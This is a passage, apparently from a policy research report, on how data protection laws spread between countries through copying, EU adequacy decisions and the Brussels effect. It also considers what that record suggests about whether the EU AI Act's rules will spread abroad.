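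Laws that are nearly identical tend to come from neighbouring countries, and this regional grouping was more common than direct copying of the Directive or the GDPR. Some of the clearest examples concern the legal grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. Antigua and Barbuda's law has six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a person's vital interests, the administration of justice, and functions conferred by law. Barbados has the same six in the same order, plus a seventh for the organisation's own legitimate interests. The laws of Zambia and Zimbabwe share a different pattern, with a ground for the public interest and no mention of the administration of justice.

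Neighbours diverge more on heavier duties. *Global trends in privacy laws* (Annear, Bird and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy impact assessments, which are formal reviews of a project's risks to personal data, among the new features of the GDPR that have become conventional around the world. Yet Zambia requires them in three situations and neighbouring Zimbabwe in none. Barbados requires one when a new technology is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, while Trinidad and Tobago requires one only for projects by public bodies.

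Countries that copy from their neighbours can adopt European ideas without much of the European wording. If Barbados adapts a European text and a neighbour adapts the Barbadian one, the neighbour's law may differ considerably in wording from the GDPR even though most of its content began there. Measuring only each law's distance from the EU text would therefore understate the EU's influence. It would also not show which government's draft the next adopter is likely to work from.

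### Four close pairs and a short gap

Similar wording alone doesn't show why a legislature chose it. McNicholas and Crum used timing to distinguish learning from emulation (which they call "imitating"). A government that learns from a foreign law has to wait until that law has been in force long enough to judge, so a very short gap between two similar laws suggests emulation.

Researchers measured the gap between the two laws in each of the four most similar pairs of data protection laws. They did the same for 20 gaming compacts (agreements between American states and Native American tribes on casino gambling) and for ten bills of rights from countries with a shared legal origin.

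| Kind of text | Average Jaccard / cosine distance | Similar pairs, by Jaccard / cosine | Average gap between the four closest pairs, by Jaccard / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection laws | 0.752 / 0.386 | 14.1% / 1.4% | 3.5 / 3.5 years |
| Gaming compacts | 0.824 / 0.422 | 12.6% / 7.4% | 8.5 / 8.75 years |
| Bills of rights | 0.840 / 0.604 | 0% / 0% | 38.5 / 28 years |

Data protection laws spread with few pauses. Periods of stasis made up 13.5% of their history, compared with 52% for patient-classification systems in health care and 76% for gaming compacts. McNicholas and Crum concluded that emulation appears to drive many new adoptions more than learning does.

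The timing argument is sound but limited for the closest pairs. Pending data protection bills seem to take about four years on average to become law, so the second country in a typical close pair was probably already drafting when the first one legislated, and would have had little chance to study the effects of its neighbour's law.

But four pairs are a very small sample. If the comparison covered all 148 laws, there were 10,878 possible pairs, and the four closest are about 0.04% of them. Ten bills of rights make only 45 pairs, so the four closest there are nearly a tenth of the total. The closest pairs in a much larger collection will be nearer to duplicates simply because there are more pairs to pick from, and duplicates are likely to date from about the same time.

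A common source would also produce a short gap. Two first laws picked at random would be roughly 14 years apart, going by the decade totals in Greenleaf's series, so 3.5 years is short. But two laws picked at random from the eight years after the GDPR's adoption would be less than three years apart on average. Two governments that each adapted the GDPR in those years could easily produce one of the closest pairs without looking at each other's work.

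A country that passed its law soon after a neighbour did may still have learned from Europe. A government legislating in 2019 could examine more than twenty years of experience with the Directive, even if its neighbour's law was only three years old. It might have judged the European results good and then borrowed the neighbour's text because it was shorter, or because the two countries had similar courts.

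### Shared advisers and common pressure

An international network of specialists who know these laws can produce matching statutes without either government copying the other. A heading in McNicholas and Crum's presentation calls this network "The Data Protection Epistemic Community". Saliou gives the example of an association of French-speaking data protection authorities, founded in 2007, which revised Madagascar's draft law and exchanged information with its justice ministry before the law passed. Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries have had a similar network since 2003 and Commonwealth countries since 2013. She also cites a study by the campaign group Privacy International, which found that Asian countries with similar approaches often shared a colonial past, more than geography or tradition.

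Countries may also have been responding to a common pressure. Saliou notes that the 2008 trade agreement between the EU and a group of Caribbean states required those states to set up data protection regimes. Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, and Trinidad and Tobago all belong to the group, so they had the same reason to legislate, regardless of what their neighbours did. *The European General Data Protection Regulation*, an article on the globalisation of privacy standards, describes a more general pressure that grew as more countries joined the data protection "club", along with wider networks of policy specialists.

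Pressure explains why countries legislate at around the same time better than it explains why they choose the same words. A country can meet a duty to have a data protection regime without listing the same six legal grounds in the same order as other countries. Identical lists are better evidence of a shared draft, which could have come from a neighbour's statute, a consultant or a regional model law. The source of the draft matters for a forecast. If governments copy each other, each new law makes the next one easier, but if a few advisers write most of the laws, the pace depends on where those advisers work and who pays them.

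Drafting records that discuss the burdens or benefits foreign laws had produced would be better evidence of learning. Researchers can look for such records in case studies, but a few cases cannot show how common learning is across 148 adopters.

### Japan and Singapore

Zhang tracked data protection rules in Japan and Singapore from the 1990s to the early 2020s, using a list of 28 provisions. For each period, she counted the European elements that each country added.

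| | First period | Second period | Third period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 (by 2005) | 12 (by 2016) | 2 (by 2022) | 17 |
| Singapore | 4 (by 2002) | 3 (by 2013) | 2 (by 2022) | 9 |

The totals overstate the difference between the two countries because they leave out provisions that Zhang treated as already present. For instance, Singapore's score doesn't count the rights to see and correct one's data, because its voluntary code of 2002 already included them.

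Zhang attributes most of the change in Japan to socialisation, by which she means taking on foreign norms through long contact with the people and institutions that hold them. Japan joined the OECD in 1964 and helped write its 1980 privacy guidelines. Masao Horibe, who was in the expert group that drafted them, became a key figure in drafting Japan's own law and later chaired the country's regulator. Japan and the EU also held decades of talks on trade, technology and, eventually, data. Japan adopted the largest group of European elements in its 2015 amendments, twenty years after the Directive.

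She found that competition was the main force in Singapore. Hong Kong, a rival trading centre, had enacted a privacy law in the mid-1990s. In 2002 a Singaporean advisory committee criticised the country's existing e-commerce code for ignoring the Directive's rule on data transfers, and warned that local businesses could suffer. The committee produced a new voluntary code, but Singapore did not enact a binding statute until 2012. The statute remains business-friendly, and its stated aims include trust and competitiveness.

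Emulation was not the main force in either country. This contradicts McNicholas and Crum less than it seems to, because Zhang defines emulation differently. She uses it to mean reproducing a foreign text with minimal adaptation, and uses learning to mean choosing and adjusting the parts that seem effective or suitable. McNicholas and Crum ask only whether a government waited for results. They would therefore class a country that carefully rewrote a foreign law before anyone knew its effects as an imitator, while Zhang would class it as a learner.

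Her evidence of learning has the same weakness. Japanese officials referred to Convention 108 and the Directive while drafting their 2003 law, which proves that they had read European texts but not that they had examined how well those texts worked.

Japan and Singapore are also unusual adopters. Both are rich, with large legal professions and governments able to spend a decade on a bill. Small states with few specialist drafters have more to gain from a ready-made text, and the near-copies in the Caribbean fit that explanation. A 2024 study by G. P. Corning, which Zhang also cites, found a mixture of influences in the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Domestic demand for regulation grew as their economies went digital, and the GDPR was available as a template.

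The evidence suggests that countries in some regions quickly reused existing texts, but it does not show that most of the 148 adopters copied blindly. The two best-documented cases were slow and selective. A forecaster should expect both patterns, with quick reuse more likely where a government has little capacity to write its own law.

### Law on paper and law in practice

Nieuwesteeg coded the text of the laws and warned that practice could be very different. In the index he built from the six features, Mexico ranked first of 71 and Mauritius sixth, but he said he would not recommend storing data in either country. The Philippines ranked fourth, although the regulator provided for in its 2012 law did not yet exist.

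His country tables show seven places with a law but no regulator, among them Chile, India, Indonesia and Japan. Japan's main privacy law for companies dates from 2003, but its independent data protection commission came only with the 2015 amendments, according to Zhang. Singapore took about a year to set up its regulator. Saudi Arabia and Thailand each had a regulator before they had a data protection statute, according to Nieuwesteeg.

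Of the 71 countries and territories, 48 had a maximum fine below €100,000 or no fine at all, and only five had a maximum above €1 million. If the maximum is €100,000 and a company has a one in a hundred chance of being caught, breaking the law has an expected cost of €1,000, which is probably less than the cost of complying. These figures predate the GDPR, which raised the maximum fine in the EU far above these levels. The chance of being caught still depends on each regulator's staff and budget, which can't be determined from the text of a law.

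Later adopters may find this harder. Clarisse Girot, who then ran the Asian office of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Saliou's publication in 2021 that the GDPR was a "disproportionate" standard for some states. They were taking on decades of European rules within a few years, she said, including impact assessments, certification and codes of conduct, and their companies and authorities lacked the means to carry them out. Courts and regulators also interpret the same words differently. Barbados, Zambia and Zimbabwe all let organisations use data for "legitimate interests", but how much that permits depends on national decisions that can't be found by comparing the texts of the laws.

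McNicholas and Crum predict that economic pressure makes laws most alike but protection least effective, because a government that legislates to satisfy a trading partner mainly needs the right text. They expect governments that adopt a model because they think it is best practice to produce slightly less uniform laws that work better. They base this on theory and do not test it against enforcement records. If they are right, AI statutes could converge quickly while the constraints on companies still differ in practice. Nieuwesteeg proposed measuring practice through regulators' budgets, audits and fines, and an AI forecast would need the same kind of data.

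### What makes a template easy to copy

The parts of data protection law that spread most easily were clear and self-contained. A drafter can copy a list of six legal grounds for processing data into another statute with few changes. Impact assessments, by contrast, depend on guidance, trained staff and a regulator able to review them, and even neighbouring countries differ on whether to require them. This may be why the European model spread in a simplified form.

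Low cost, especially to the government, also makes data protection laws easy to adopt. A parliament can pass one without funding a regulator to enforce it, as the early record of the Philippines suggests, and leave companies to bear most of the remaining expense.

Finally, more countries copy a template when experienced people are available to adapt it. Data protection regulators formed networks around shared languages and legal traditions, and their members could revise a ministry's draft or train its staff. These networks took many years to build, and the French-speaking association was founded 34 years after Sweden's first law. An AI statute that is long, needs technical testing and has few experienced regulators to help adapt it would lack much of what made quick copying possible.

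## How much did the EU's adequacy test drive adoption?

Many governments copied the text of their data protection laws, but that doesn't explain why they wanted a law. A common explanation is that they hoped for an EU adequacy decision, which would make it easier for their companies to handle European data. If that hope drove most adoptions, the spread of data protection laws would be a poor guide to the spread of AI laws, because the AI Act offers foreign governments nothing similar.

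### How a country passes the test

Under EU law, an organisation may send personal data out of the EU only if one of several legal routes covers the transfer. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the GDPR, so they count as inside the EU for this purpose. An adequacy decision is the simplest route, because it lets companies send data to the country it covers as freely as to another member state.

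Several European countries restricted transfers of personal data before the EU did. According to Schwartz's *Global Data Privacy* (2019), they required "equivalent protection" abroad. The EU's 1995 Directive kept that standard among member states but required only "adequate" protection elsewhere. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice largely removed the difference by ruling that adequate means "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU.

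The Commission looks at a country's practice as well as its legislation. Article 45 of the GDPR requires it to consider the rule of law, human rights, general and sectoral legislation, and how the country implements its rules. The Commission also considers whether the country has an independent regulator and which international commitments it has made.

An adequacy decision takes four formal steps. The Commission proposes it, the European Data Protection Board (made up of the national regulators) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it. Talks usually come first and can take years. Japan began negotiating in January 2017, reached an agreement in principle in July 2018 and received its decision in January 2019. Brazil's formal procedure took only four months, from September 2025 to January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually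 Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

The Commission periodically reviews its adequacy decisions and can amend, suspend or repeal them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, can ask it to change or withdraw a decision if they think it exceeded its powers. So far the reviews have been lenient. In January 2024 the Commission kept all eleven Directive-era decisions it examined, as Digital Watch's *European Commission maintains adequacy decisions for data flows to 11 countries* reports. Only the first two American arrangements have ended, both because the Court of Justice struck them down.

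### Trading without a decision

Companies in countries without an adequacy decision can still receive European data, but at a higher cost.

| Route | What it covers | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | A whole country, or named sectors or companies | The government has to negotiate it |
| Standard contractual clauses | Transfers between organisations that sign an EU-approved contract | Fixed wording, with new paperwork when the processing changes |
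| Binding corporate rules | Transfers within one multinational group | Slow and expensive approval by EU regulators |
| Consent and other exceptions | Mostly occasional transfers | Regulators interpret the exceptions narrowly |

European companies use the standard contractual clauses widely, according to surveys cited in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023). The costs of complying with them fall hardest on small firms, which may have to hire consultants to map their data and auditors to check their suppliers. An adequacy decision therefore saves a country's exporters money on trade that most of them could already conduct.

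National law still matters when companies use the fallbacks. Since a 2020 Court of Justice ruling, a company using the standard clauses also has to check whether the destination country's law, especially on government surveillance, would prevent the contract from protecting the data. A good national law makes that check easier to pass.

### Three arrangements with the United States

The United States has never formally asked the Commission to find its law adequate. Schwartz quotes the lawyer Christopher Wolf, who expected the answer to be "request denied". The two sides instead negotiated arrangements that cover only companies that choose to join.

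Under the first arrangement, the Safe Harbor of 2000, American companies promised to follow seven principles, including notice, security and people's access to their own data. The Clinton administration preferred self-regulation to a general privacy law, and the Commission was in a weak position to insist on such a law because some EU members had not yet fully implemented the Directive. About 4,500 companies had joined the Safe Harbor by 2015.

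That year the Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor in a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed the extent of American surveillance, and the Safe Harbor let national security demands override its principles. Its replacement, the Privacy Shield of 2016, made companies answer complaints faster and accept liability for data they passed on. American intelligence officials also gave written assurances against mass surveillance. The Court struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020, again largely because of surveillance.

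The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. President Biden had prepared for it with an executive order that limited intelligence gathering and created a court to review complaints. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework was still in place in September 2026, when Rijo (2026) called it strained in *Explaining data adequacy*.

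The adequacy test changed how thousands of American companies handle European data and helped to change the rules for American intelligence agencies. It did not persuade Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law. The threat to cut off data was also weaker in practice than in law. After the 2015 ruling, regulators gave companies time to switch to other legal routes for transfers. After the 2020 ruling, the EU and the United States had no arrangement for three years, but most transfers continued under contractual clauses. Enforcement did reach some services. Chander and Schwartz report in *Privacy and/or Trade* that the Austrian and French regulators found that websites using Google Analytics were breaking the law.

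### Negotiating with Japan

Japan took the ordinary route and changed its law. Greenleaf's 2014 book chapter on Japanese privacy law was titled "The Illusion of Protection". Amendments in 2015 gave people more rights, strengthened the regulator and restricted transfers of data out of Japan. The Commission then negotiated further rules, some of which protect only data from the EU. For example, Japan agreed to treat information about trade union membership and sexual orientation as sensitive if it came from the EU, but did not extend that protection to the same information about people in Japan.

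Schwartz concludes from the Japanese and American cases that the EU negotiates flexibly rather than simply imposing its rules. He argues that Japan chose the European model partly on its merits, much as it had adopted a civil code based on Germany's in 1896. Japan also had an economic motive, since it was then negotiating a large trade agreement with the EU. It secured a decision under which each side recognised the other's data protection as adequate.

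Both of his cases involve very large economies, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission treats small ones. The evidence on smaller countries is mixed. Argentina obtained a favourable decision of only four pages in 2003, which some observers saw as a reward for being an early adopter in Latin America. Burkina Faso did not obtain one, although Wolf found similarities between the two cases. The Commission said in 2017 that it would consider whether a country could serve as a model for its region, which favours a region's first good candidate over later ones.

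An adequacy decision is also imperfect evidence that a country's law has converged with the GDPR. Japan's decision relies partly on special rules that cover only European data, so its domestic law can remain further from the GDPR than the decision suggests.

### Nine countries outside Europe

By December 2026, the European Commission had recognised 16 countries and territories as providing adequate data protection. Its *Data protection adequacy for non-EU countries* page lists 15, and its *Adequacy decisions* page records a decision for Brazil in January 2026. The Commission has also recognised one international organisation, the European Patent Organisation.

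Seven of the 16 are in Europe: Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The other nine are below, with the year of each country's first data protection law as Greenleaf counts it.

| Country | First law | Adequacy decision |
|---|---|---|
| United States (participating companies only) | 1974 | 2023, after earlier decisions in 2000 and 2016 |
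| Israel | 1981 | 2011 |
| Canada (commercial organisations only) | 1982 | 2001 |
| New Zealand | 1993 | 2012 |
| South Korea | 1994 | 2021 |
| Argentina | 2000 | 2003 |
| Japan | 2003 | 2019 |
| Uruguay | 2008 | 2012 |
| Brazil | 2018 | 2026 |

By Greenleaf's count, about 123 of the 176 countries with a law in January 2026 were outside Europe. The EU has recognised nine of those 123 as adequate, or 7%. Chander and Schwartz similarly found that the EU had recognised well under 10% of the world's data protection laws when the total was 157. Their figure leaves out the European territories and small states on the EU's adequacy list. With those included, the EU had recognised about 11% of non-EU laws then, and the share is about the same now.

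Even 7% overstates how many first laws the adequacy test could have caused. Five of the nine countries had a law before the 1995 Directive created the EU-wide test, so they can't have passed it to meet that test. Only Argentina, Japan, Uruguay and Brazil passed their first law afterwards and later obtained an adequacy decision. They make up about 3% of the roughly 117 countries outside Europe that have passed a first law since 1995.

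EU membership was a stronger incentive than adequacy for passing a first law. Eleven of today's 27 members passed their first data protection law in 1995 or later, because the Directive already bound them or because they had to adopt its rules to join. That is nearly three times the number of non-European countries that passed a first law and later obtained adequacy.

The adequacy test seems to have influenced revisions more than first laws, so a count of first laws misses some of its effect. Japan's 2015 amendments and its later special rules are the clearest example. Switzerland, which has had an adequacy decision since 2000, set out to replace its law partly to keep that decision.

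### Can the hope of adequacy explain more?

A government may legislate because it hopes for an adequacy decision that it never receives, or receives much later. Brazil waited more than seven years after passing its law, and Japan waited sixteen. Counting only the decisions granted therefore understates the test's influence.

Kenya, a current example, passed its law in 2019 and concluded talks with the EU on a proposed adequacy arrangement in November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). McGrath and Kassait (2026), the EU commissioner and the Kenyan data commissioner responsible for the talks, presented it in their *Joint press statement* as the first such partnership between the EU and an African country. Musoba (2026), in *Kenya Nears EU Data Agreement for Outsourcing Ambitions*, links it to Kenya's plans to attract outsourcing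 work, which often involves handling foreign customers' data. Singapore still has no adequacy decision, although an official committee there worried about European transfer rules as early as 2002.

A government that wants adequacy can strengthen its case by joining Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider a country's international commitments, and its preamble mentions this treaty by name. Joining creates an international obligation to follow basic principles that the Commission would look for anyway. An additional protocol also requires an independent regulator and limits on sending data to countries with inadequate protection.

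But membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for adequacy. Japan, South Korea and New Zealand obtained adequacy without joining. Argentina and Uruguay joined only after they had their decisions. Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia, Mauritius and Cape Verde joined but still had no decision in December 2026.

The timing of adoption is also evidence against hope of an adequacy decision as the main motive. The Court of Justice made the adequacy test stricter in 2015, which should have discouraged governments that wanted a law mainly to pass the test. Yet the rate at which countries without a law adopted one rose from 6% a year in the 2010s to about 10% in the 2020s. The GDPR arrived at almost the same time as the stricter test and drew far more attention to data protection, so the two effects are hard to separate. American states also adopted privacy laws quickly, although they had no prospect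 of adequacy decisions of their own.

Schwartz attributes much of the European model's spread to causes other than the adequacy test. He argues that a single general law is easy to transplant and that high privacy standards became attractive in their own right. Brazil's law even has almost the same name as the GDPR. These explanations fit the evidence of copying better than the theory that each government was seeking a trade benefit.

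The hope of an adequacy decision probably mattered most to middle-income countries with large outsourcing or technology industries. It is a weak explanation for why small states that sell few digital services to Europe adopted data protection laws. To estimate how many countries belong in each group, researchers would need to check drafting records from many countries to see whether ministers mentioned adequacy before the laws passed.

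### What a decision is worth

Ferracane and colleagues estimated the trade benefit with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their economic size and barriers such as distance. They tested whether countries traded more digital goods and services than predicted once an adequacy decision applied, after accounting for trade agreements and other data arrangements.

An EU adequacy decision was associated with 6% to 14% more digital trade, depending on how broadly digital trade was defined. The gain was equivalent to a cut in trade costs of up to 9%. In a simpler comparison, trade did not rise significantly in the five years before a decision, which makes it less likely that the Commission was just recognising partners whose trade was already growing.

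Countries with adequacy also traded more with each other. Ferracane and colleagues call this a club effect and found that about 7% of digital trade within supply chains, measured by value added, shifted towards the club. For example, an American company that handles European data can outsource some of the work more cheaply to a country that also has adequacy. Case studies of Argentina and New Zealand, which compared each with a group of similar countries, found the same pattern. Argentina gained mainly through trade with the United States, and New Zealand through trade with other members of the club.

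The main result depends heavily on the EU's trade with the United States. The largest measured benefit therefore went to a partner with no comprehensive privacy law, so the estimate is a weaker guide to what a government gains by passing one. The trade data also end in 2018, before the adequacy decisions for Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Brazil.

A rough calculation suggests that the incentive to seek adequacy grows with a country's digital sales to the EU. If a country sells €100 million of digital services a year to the EU, and adequacy would raise that by 10%, it gains €10 million a year in sales, not profit. If the government sees a one in ten chance of being granted adequacy, the expected gain is €1 million a year, probably starting several years later. Under the same assumptions, a country selling €5 billion would expect to gain €50 million a year, which could justify a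 new regulator and years of negotiation.

### More than sixty other tests

The EU is no longer the only judge of foreign privacy laws. Chander and Schwartz found that more than sixty countries outside the EU permit or require their own adequacy reviews before data can leave. They give the total as 61 in one place and 65 in another, and 65 is half of the 130 non-EU countries that had a privacy law at the time.

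These tests spread along with the European model. The restriction on transfers dates from the 1995 Directive, and governments that copy European law often copy it too, as Japan did in 2015. The results vary widely. Russia treats every party to Convention 108 as adequate without examining enforcement, and has recognised several African countries that the EU has not, including Angola and Gabon. Colombia accepts the United States without the special arrangement the EU requires. Monaco issued a new list in September 2026 (Journal de Monaco, *Arrêté Ministériel n° 2026-548 du 30 septembre 2026*, 2026).

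The additional tests could make adoption self-reinforcing. When only the EU applied a test, a country without a law risked restrictions on data transfers from one large market. Now it may face restrictions from dozens of countries, some of them neighbours or major customers, and some of their tests are easier to pass than the EU's. This would help explain why countries without a law became more likely to adopt one as more countries legislated. But a test has little effect if the government never uses it, and the count of sixty includes laws that only permit reviews. Chander and Schwartz also warn that so many different tests raise costs, particularly for small companies in poorer countries.

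### The AI Act has no equivalent

The AI Act applies to a company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. A Kenyan firm that sells software in Germany for sorting job applications, for example, has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems whether or not Kenya has an AI law. If Kenya copied the Act in full, the firm would have the same European duties plus a set of Kenyan ones. By contrast, if the EU found Kenya's data protection adequate, the firm would spend less on handling its German customers' data.

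The Act comes closest to foreign recognition in its rules on testing. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Providers do this themselves for most high-risk uses, including hiring, but an independent "notified body" must take part for some others, including certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices.

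Article 39 lets the EU authorise testing bodies from other countries to do this work if the EU has an agreement with the country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The Act's preamble also encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements, under which each side accepts the other's test results. Such an agreement could save a Japanese manufacturer the cost of a second assessment in Europe. But the Japanese body would test against European rules, so Japan could benefit without passing an AI law.

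European regulators largely lose control of personal data once it leaves the EU, so they have to rely on the law of the country that receives it. They have less need to judge the law of the country an AI system comes from, because once the system enters the EU they can inspect it, fine the seller or take it off the market. Rules on how developers build and test frontier models abroad are a partial exception.

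To create an AI version of adequacy, the EU would need new provisions setting out which parts of a foreign AI law must match its own and who would judge and review those laws. The provisions would also have to give companies from approved countries a real saving, for example by accepting compliance with their home law in place of a European assessment. Few countries yet have a binding general AI law or an experienced regulator to enforce one, so few could qualify soon.

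A harsher adequacy test for AI would restrict AI systems from countries without an approved law, just as the GDPR restricts data transfers, and this would conflict with trade rules. According to Chander and Schwartz, the 1994 General Agreement on Trade in Services included an exception for measures needed to protect personal data. That exception would not cover AI risks unrelated to privacy, so restrictions based on those risks would need another justification.

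A forecaster who applies the privacy record to AI should therefore remove the effect of adequacy from it. The correction to the speed of adoption is probably modest. If the hope of adequacy decided as many as one in five recent first laws, an annual adoption rate of 10% among countries that lack a law would fall to 8% without it. The correction for convergence should be larger, because the adequacy test rewarded governments for staying close to the European model when they revised their laws. Companies that sell AI in Europe may still press their own governments to match the EU's rules, but a government would not lose an adequacy decision by writing a very different AI law.

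## Do market size and trade pressure push AI rules outward or hold them back?

EU rules can spread abroad even when the EU offers foreign governments nothing in return. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow the rules in Europe, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this process in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Columbia Law School's summary of the article distinguishes it from coercion, in which a government uses threats or sanctions to make others adopt a rule.

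Governments have used coercion both to spread laws and to block them. Trade negotiators have required other countries to pass new laws as a condition of market access, and the United States now threatens tariffs to stop other countries from taxing or regulating American technology companies.

### Five conditions for spread through companies

Bradford sets five conditions for EU rules to spread through companies' own choices. The EU market has to be too large for foreign firms to give up. The EU needs regulators with the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. Those rules have to be stricter than the rules elsewhere, or foreign firms would have nothing to change. They have to apply to something that can't easily leave the EU, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as investment capital. Finally, it has to be difficult or expensive for firms to make a separate version of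 a product for the EU.

Personal data meets the first four conditions well. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer them goods or services or monitor their behaviour. EU law generally requires a website to get consent before it tracks a visitor, while California lets it track people until they object. Regulators also enforce the rules. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) cites 833 fines in the EU, totalling about €3 billion, for processing personal data without a sufficient legal basis.

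Personal data meets the fifth condition only partly. A website can estimate a visitor's location and ask for consent in Berlin but not in Sydney. It is probably harder to run separate systems for each country to store and delete data.

AI products have the same large market, but the other conditions vary more. The EU's AI regulators are new. The Act is strict mainly about high-risk uses, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market when the Commission proposed the law. European users can't move away, but a developer can withhold a product from them. This option matters most for frontier models. The cost of making two versions depends on where in development the rules require a change. A company that has to train its model on different data may need two models, while one that only has to add a notice can show it to European users alone.

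Suppose a company has built a hiring tool that complies with the AI Act, and maintaining a second, non-compliant version for other countries would cost €2 million a year. If selling the compliant version everywhere would cost €1 million a year in lost sales and extra paperwork outside Europe, the company will sell only that version. If it would cost €3 million, the company will maintain both. The Brussels effect therefore depends on how much the rules reduce a product's value outside Europe and how expensive it is to maintain separate versions.

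### Two forecasts from 2022

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that parts of it would spread through both companies and foreign laws. They expected companies to apply EU standards abroad most often in medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity were especially likely to spread. They expected less effect on credit scoring and government systems because those markets are more regional.

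Governments might copy the EU's AI Act for four reasons. They might judge it to be good regulation, or encounter it in international negotiations where the EU promotes it. Companies that already followed EU rules would face less extra work if their own country adopted similar ones. The EU could also reward governments that copy the Act, for instance through trade rules.

Alex Engler reached a more cautious conclusion the same year in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He expected a clear effect on AI inside products that the EU already regulated, such as cars and medical devices, because manufacturers save money by running one production process. But he thought the EU would share the writing of the detailed standards with foreign manufacturers, international standards bodies and other governments.

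For AI used in services such as hiring, Engler distinguished international platforms from local software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily change them for Europe alone. A firm that builds separate hiring models for different clients and languages can apply the EU rules only where it has to. It might keep performance logs everywhere, since they are cheap and useful, but limit expensive human oversight to its European models.

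The two forecasts differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both predicted a strong effect on regulated products and a weak one on localised systems. Engler actually expected a stronger effect than Siegmann and Anderljung did from the rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI. He thought most websites would add the notice worldwide because it costs almost nothing, while they saw only a modest chance that companies would extend such transparency measures abroad.

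### How many companies cite the AI Act?

The Thomson Reuters Foundation has the largest set of data on what companies disclose about AI. It used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies, and analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. (She gives the sample as 2,973.)

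That 47% is a share of a small group of about 205 companies, or 7% of the sample. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), 13% of the companies say they follow a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those name the AI Act. About 96 of the companies that name it are outside the EU. The Foundation also gives 28.7% instead of 13%, but most of its sector figures are below 15%, so 13% fits the data better.

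Companies outside the EU are also under-represented among those that cite the Act, since they make up at least 77% of the sample. Combining the regional shares in Hajdari's article with the Foundation's regional totals gives these approximate rates:

| Headquarters | Companies in sample | Companies citing the AI Act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the UK | 802 | 132 | 16% |
| North America | 600 | 38 | 6% |
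| Asia | 1,279 | 27 | 2% |
| Elsewhere | 291 | 8 | 3% |

A company that cites the Act does not necessarily apply it outside Europe. An American firm with German customers may cite the Act only because it is legally bound by it there. Greenleaf argues in *EU AI Act* that this extraterritorial reach should be kept separate from other "Brussels effects". Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also that it applies to firms abroad. About one in five American IT firms in the data cite the Act, the highest rate of any American sector, and many of them have large European markets.

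A company can also cite a law without changing much in practice. Only 12.4% of the whole sample report a policy for human oversight of AI systems. The data are stronger evidence that large companies selling in Europe commonly cite the Act than that it has changed their products elsewhere.

### What websites and AI developers do

Engler used cookie banners as his example of companies applying EU privacy rules worldwide. Yu and colleagues tested how common this is. In January 2025 they visited 525 of the world's most popular websites from servers in ten countries, including Germany, Spain, the United States, Brazil and India. They could compare 420 of the sites across all ten.

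Only 119 of the 420 sites (28%) showed a banner in every country, while 97 showed none anywhere and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. About 310 sites showed a banner to German visitors, and roughly 38% of those showed one in every country. This share more directly measures how often companies extended the European practice, although other countries' privacy laws also require some kind of notice.

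The tracking mattered more than the banners. The sites connected to an average of 4.8 trackers when visited from the two EU countries and 9.7 when visited from the others. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting people in Europe but doing little for those elsewhere. They can't prove that the law caused the difference, but they compared the same websites and changed only the visitor's location.

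The effect was weaker still among websites with mainly local audiences. In Canada, Singapore, Australia, India and South Korea, an average of 40% of the global sites showed a banner, but only 14% of popular local sites did. South Korea requires consent much as the GDPR does, yet fewer than 2% of its local sites showed a banner. The Brussels effect therefore seems to depend on multinational companies, even in countries that have copied the European law.

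AI developers also adapt their privacy documents by region. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers documents that 11 developers in five countries published up to August 2025. GDPR terms were widespread, even among American and Chinese companies. The AI Act had left "only faint traces", since only the French developer Mistral cited it. Several developers kept their European commitments separate. OpenAI, for example, had a European privacy policy, and xAI moved its section on European rights into an addendum.

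This is a weak test of the AI Act, because most of the Act's duties would not appear in a privacy policy. The data also end in August 2025, just as the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. The same study gives better evidence on enforcement. A month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and its use of data for training to its privacy policy. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over its use of Europeans' data.

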